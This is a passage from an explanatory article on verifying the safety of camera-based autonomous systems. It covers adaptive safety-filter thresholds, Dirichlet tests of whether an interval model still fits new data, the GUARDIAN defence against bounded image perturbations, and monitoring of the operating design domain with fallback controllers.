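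They first tested it on a simulated car that had to avoid two obstacles, with a target failure rate of 20%. Random disturbances to speed and steering, which were absent in training, made the learned values less reliable. With both disturbances, the safety value was too low in 17.8 of about 600 steps without a filter, 3.4 with a fixed threshold and 2.4 with the adaptive one. In a harder navigation task, the averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps were:

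| | Steps with too low a safety value | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, 20% target | 36.0 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive, 10% target | 19.9 | 0.80 |

The adaptive threshold was clearly better than the fixed one, although both filters prevented most of the useful work. The theorem and these counts both concern the learned value, not collisions. If an obstacle doesn't show up in the camera image, the value can be too high by the same amount before and after the action, so the filter records no error. Huriot and colleagues assume that errors in the learned value accompany real changes in safety. They disturbed the car's motion, not its images, so the experiments don't test the method in new lighting or weather.

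### Testing whether an interval model still fits

Engineers can also check the old model against data from the new environment before they rely on it. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, published in August 2025, does this for interval models. After the model checker has computed a lower limit on the probability of safety, the researchers collect runs with known true states in the new environment and test each tile of the state space as follows:

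1. Start with a prior distribution under which all combinations of probabilities for the possible estimates are equally likely.
2. Count how often each estimate occurs in the new data, and update the prior. The result is a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each combination of probabilities is after seeing the data.
3. Draw many random combinations from it. The tile's conformance confidence is the fraction of draws in which every probability lies inside the model's interval.

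The braking detector's miss rate has an interval of 3.7% to 6.5%. If the detector misses 10 of 200 new images, the conformance confidence is about 63%, even though the observed rate of 5% is in the middle of the interval. If it misses 50 of 1,000, the confidence is about 96%. If it misses 40 of 200, the confidence is practically zero. A middling confidence can therefore mean there are too few data, and only a value near zero is strong evidence of a change.

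The main test used the simulated agent that moves towards a waypoint. In four data sets from the original environment, the conformance confidence was between 65% and 78%. The researchers then created ten shifted environments by adding a constant error of 2.45 to 3 units to the position estimates. The agent's success rate fell from 100% to between 2.5% and 50.5%, below the guaranteed 58%. The conformance confidence was zero in all ten.

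The method detects changes large enough to invalidate the guarantee. The researchers left out smaller changes because they could not tell whether the model still covered them, so the results do not show how often the test would reject a harmless change. For the Mountain Car with a camera, the main results include only new data with the original level of image noise.

The theorem also requires every tile to fit at once, but the reported figure is only the median over all tiles, so glare that affects 40% of them might not change it. If each of the 576 tiles had a confidence of 99%, the confidence in the whole model would be 0.99⁵⁷⁶, or about 0.3%. A test of every tile would need far more data per tile or wider intervals, and wider intervals lower the guaranteed probability of safety.

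### An attacker in place of a distribution

An attacker who can alter the camera's images chooses the most harmful alteration. A bound that holds for 95% of ordinary images gives no guarantee for the altered ones, because they are not a random sample of ordinary images.

*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) assumes only that the attacker can change each pixel by at most a known amount, so the unaltered image is within that distance of the received one. At every step, a network verifier computes limits on the estimates that any such image could produce. The method widens these limits by the network's error on unaltered images, and the resulting set contains the true state.

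In the toy loop, suppose the verifier finds that the estimate for the unaltered image lies between −0.1 and 0.4, and the ordinary error is at most 0.1. The true offset is then between −0.2 and 0.5. A safety filter checks whether the planned action is safe for every state in this range. If not, it chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome over the range.

Rober and colleagues tested this on an aircraft taxiing in a flight simulator. Under attack, the aircraft left the runway without the filter but stayed on it with the filter. The 100,000 simulated paths that were consistent with the computed sets also stayed on the runway. Each step took 0.032 seconds.

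The sets also adapt to the network's sensitivity. In another test, a vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. Where the landmarks' arrangement made the estimates easy to manipulate, the sets grew and the filter kept the vehicle further from the boundary.

The proof requires that, near the edge of the safe region, a single control direction be safe for every state in the set. Miao and colleagues' correction method has a similar limitation in steering.

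Size is the main obstacle. The taxiing images had 8 by 16 pixels, while LaneNet's images have 1,024 times as many. The filter also relies on a precomputed table covering all states, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values per variable, three variables need a million entries, and the runway landing's six variables would need a trillion. The theory covers a single control input, or several that engineers can treat separately.

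GUARDIAN still needs the error bound for unaltered images, which comes from calibration and may fail in new weather. A sticker on the road can change a few pixels by far more than the assumed limit.

### Declaring a domain and monitoring it

Researchers who use perception contracts instead declare an operating design domain, prove safety within it, and make no claim outside it. The machine then needs a monitor that detects when it leaves the domain and a fallback that is safe outside it. Both matter because most of the flights that Li and colleagues simulated outside their computed domains were unsafe.

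The contract's proof still does not depend on how often each condition occurs, but the monitor and the fallback can fail. The probability that a run is unprotected is at most the sum of the probabilities of three events: the guarantee fails inside the domain, the machine leaves the domain and the monitor does not detect it, and the monitor detects the exit but the fallback fails.

Suppose the guarantee fails in 5% of runs, 2% of runs leave the domain, the monitor misses a tenth of these departures, and the fallback fails in 5% of those it catches. The total failure rate is about 5.3%. If 30% of runs leave the domain in winter, the total rises to about 9.4%, so the guarantee for the whole operation is weaker even though the declared domain has not changed.

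A fallback can be simple for an aircraft that can abort its landing, but a car that enters fog on a motorway may have no safe place to stop. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) proposes a layered design for robots that infer the intentions of nearby people. It verifies a filter only where this inference should be reliable, and suggests switching to a more cautious filter elsewhere. The benefit depends on having a good measure of the inference's reliability.

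Some monitors look for any unfamiliar input. Huriot and colleagues describe an earlier filter, UNISafe, that treats unfamiliar latent states as failures and avoids them. This can protect against hazards nobody listed, but they point out that it may also keep a robot out of new places that are safe.

Declaring a domain works well for conditions that a machine can measure independently of its detector, such as ambient light. It works much less well when the relation between images and the true state changes. If someone knocks the camera slightly to one side, the images may look as familiar as before while every position estimate is wrong by the same amount. A monitor that checks only the images would not detect the error, so engineers would need another sensor or a surveyed position to find it.
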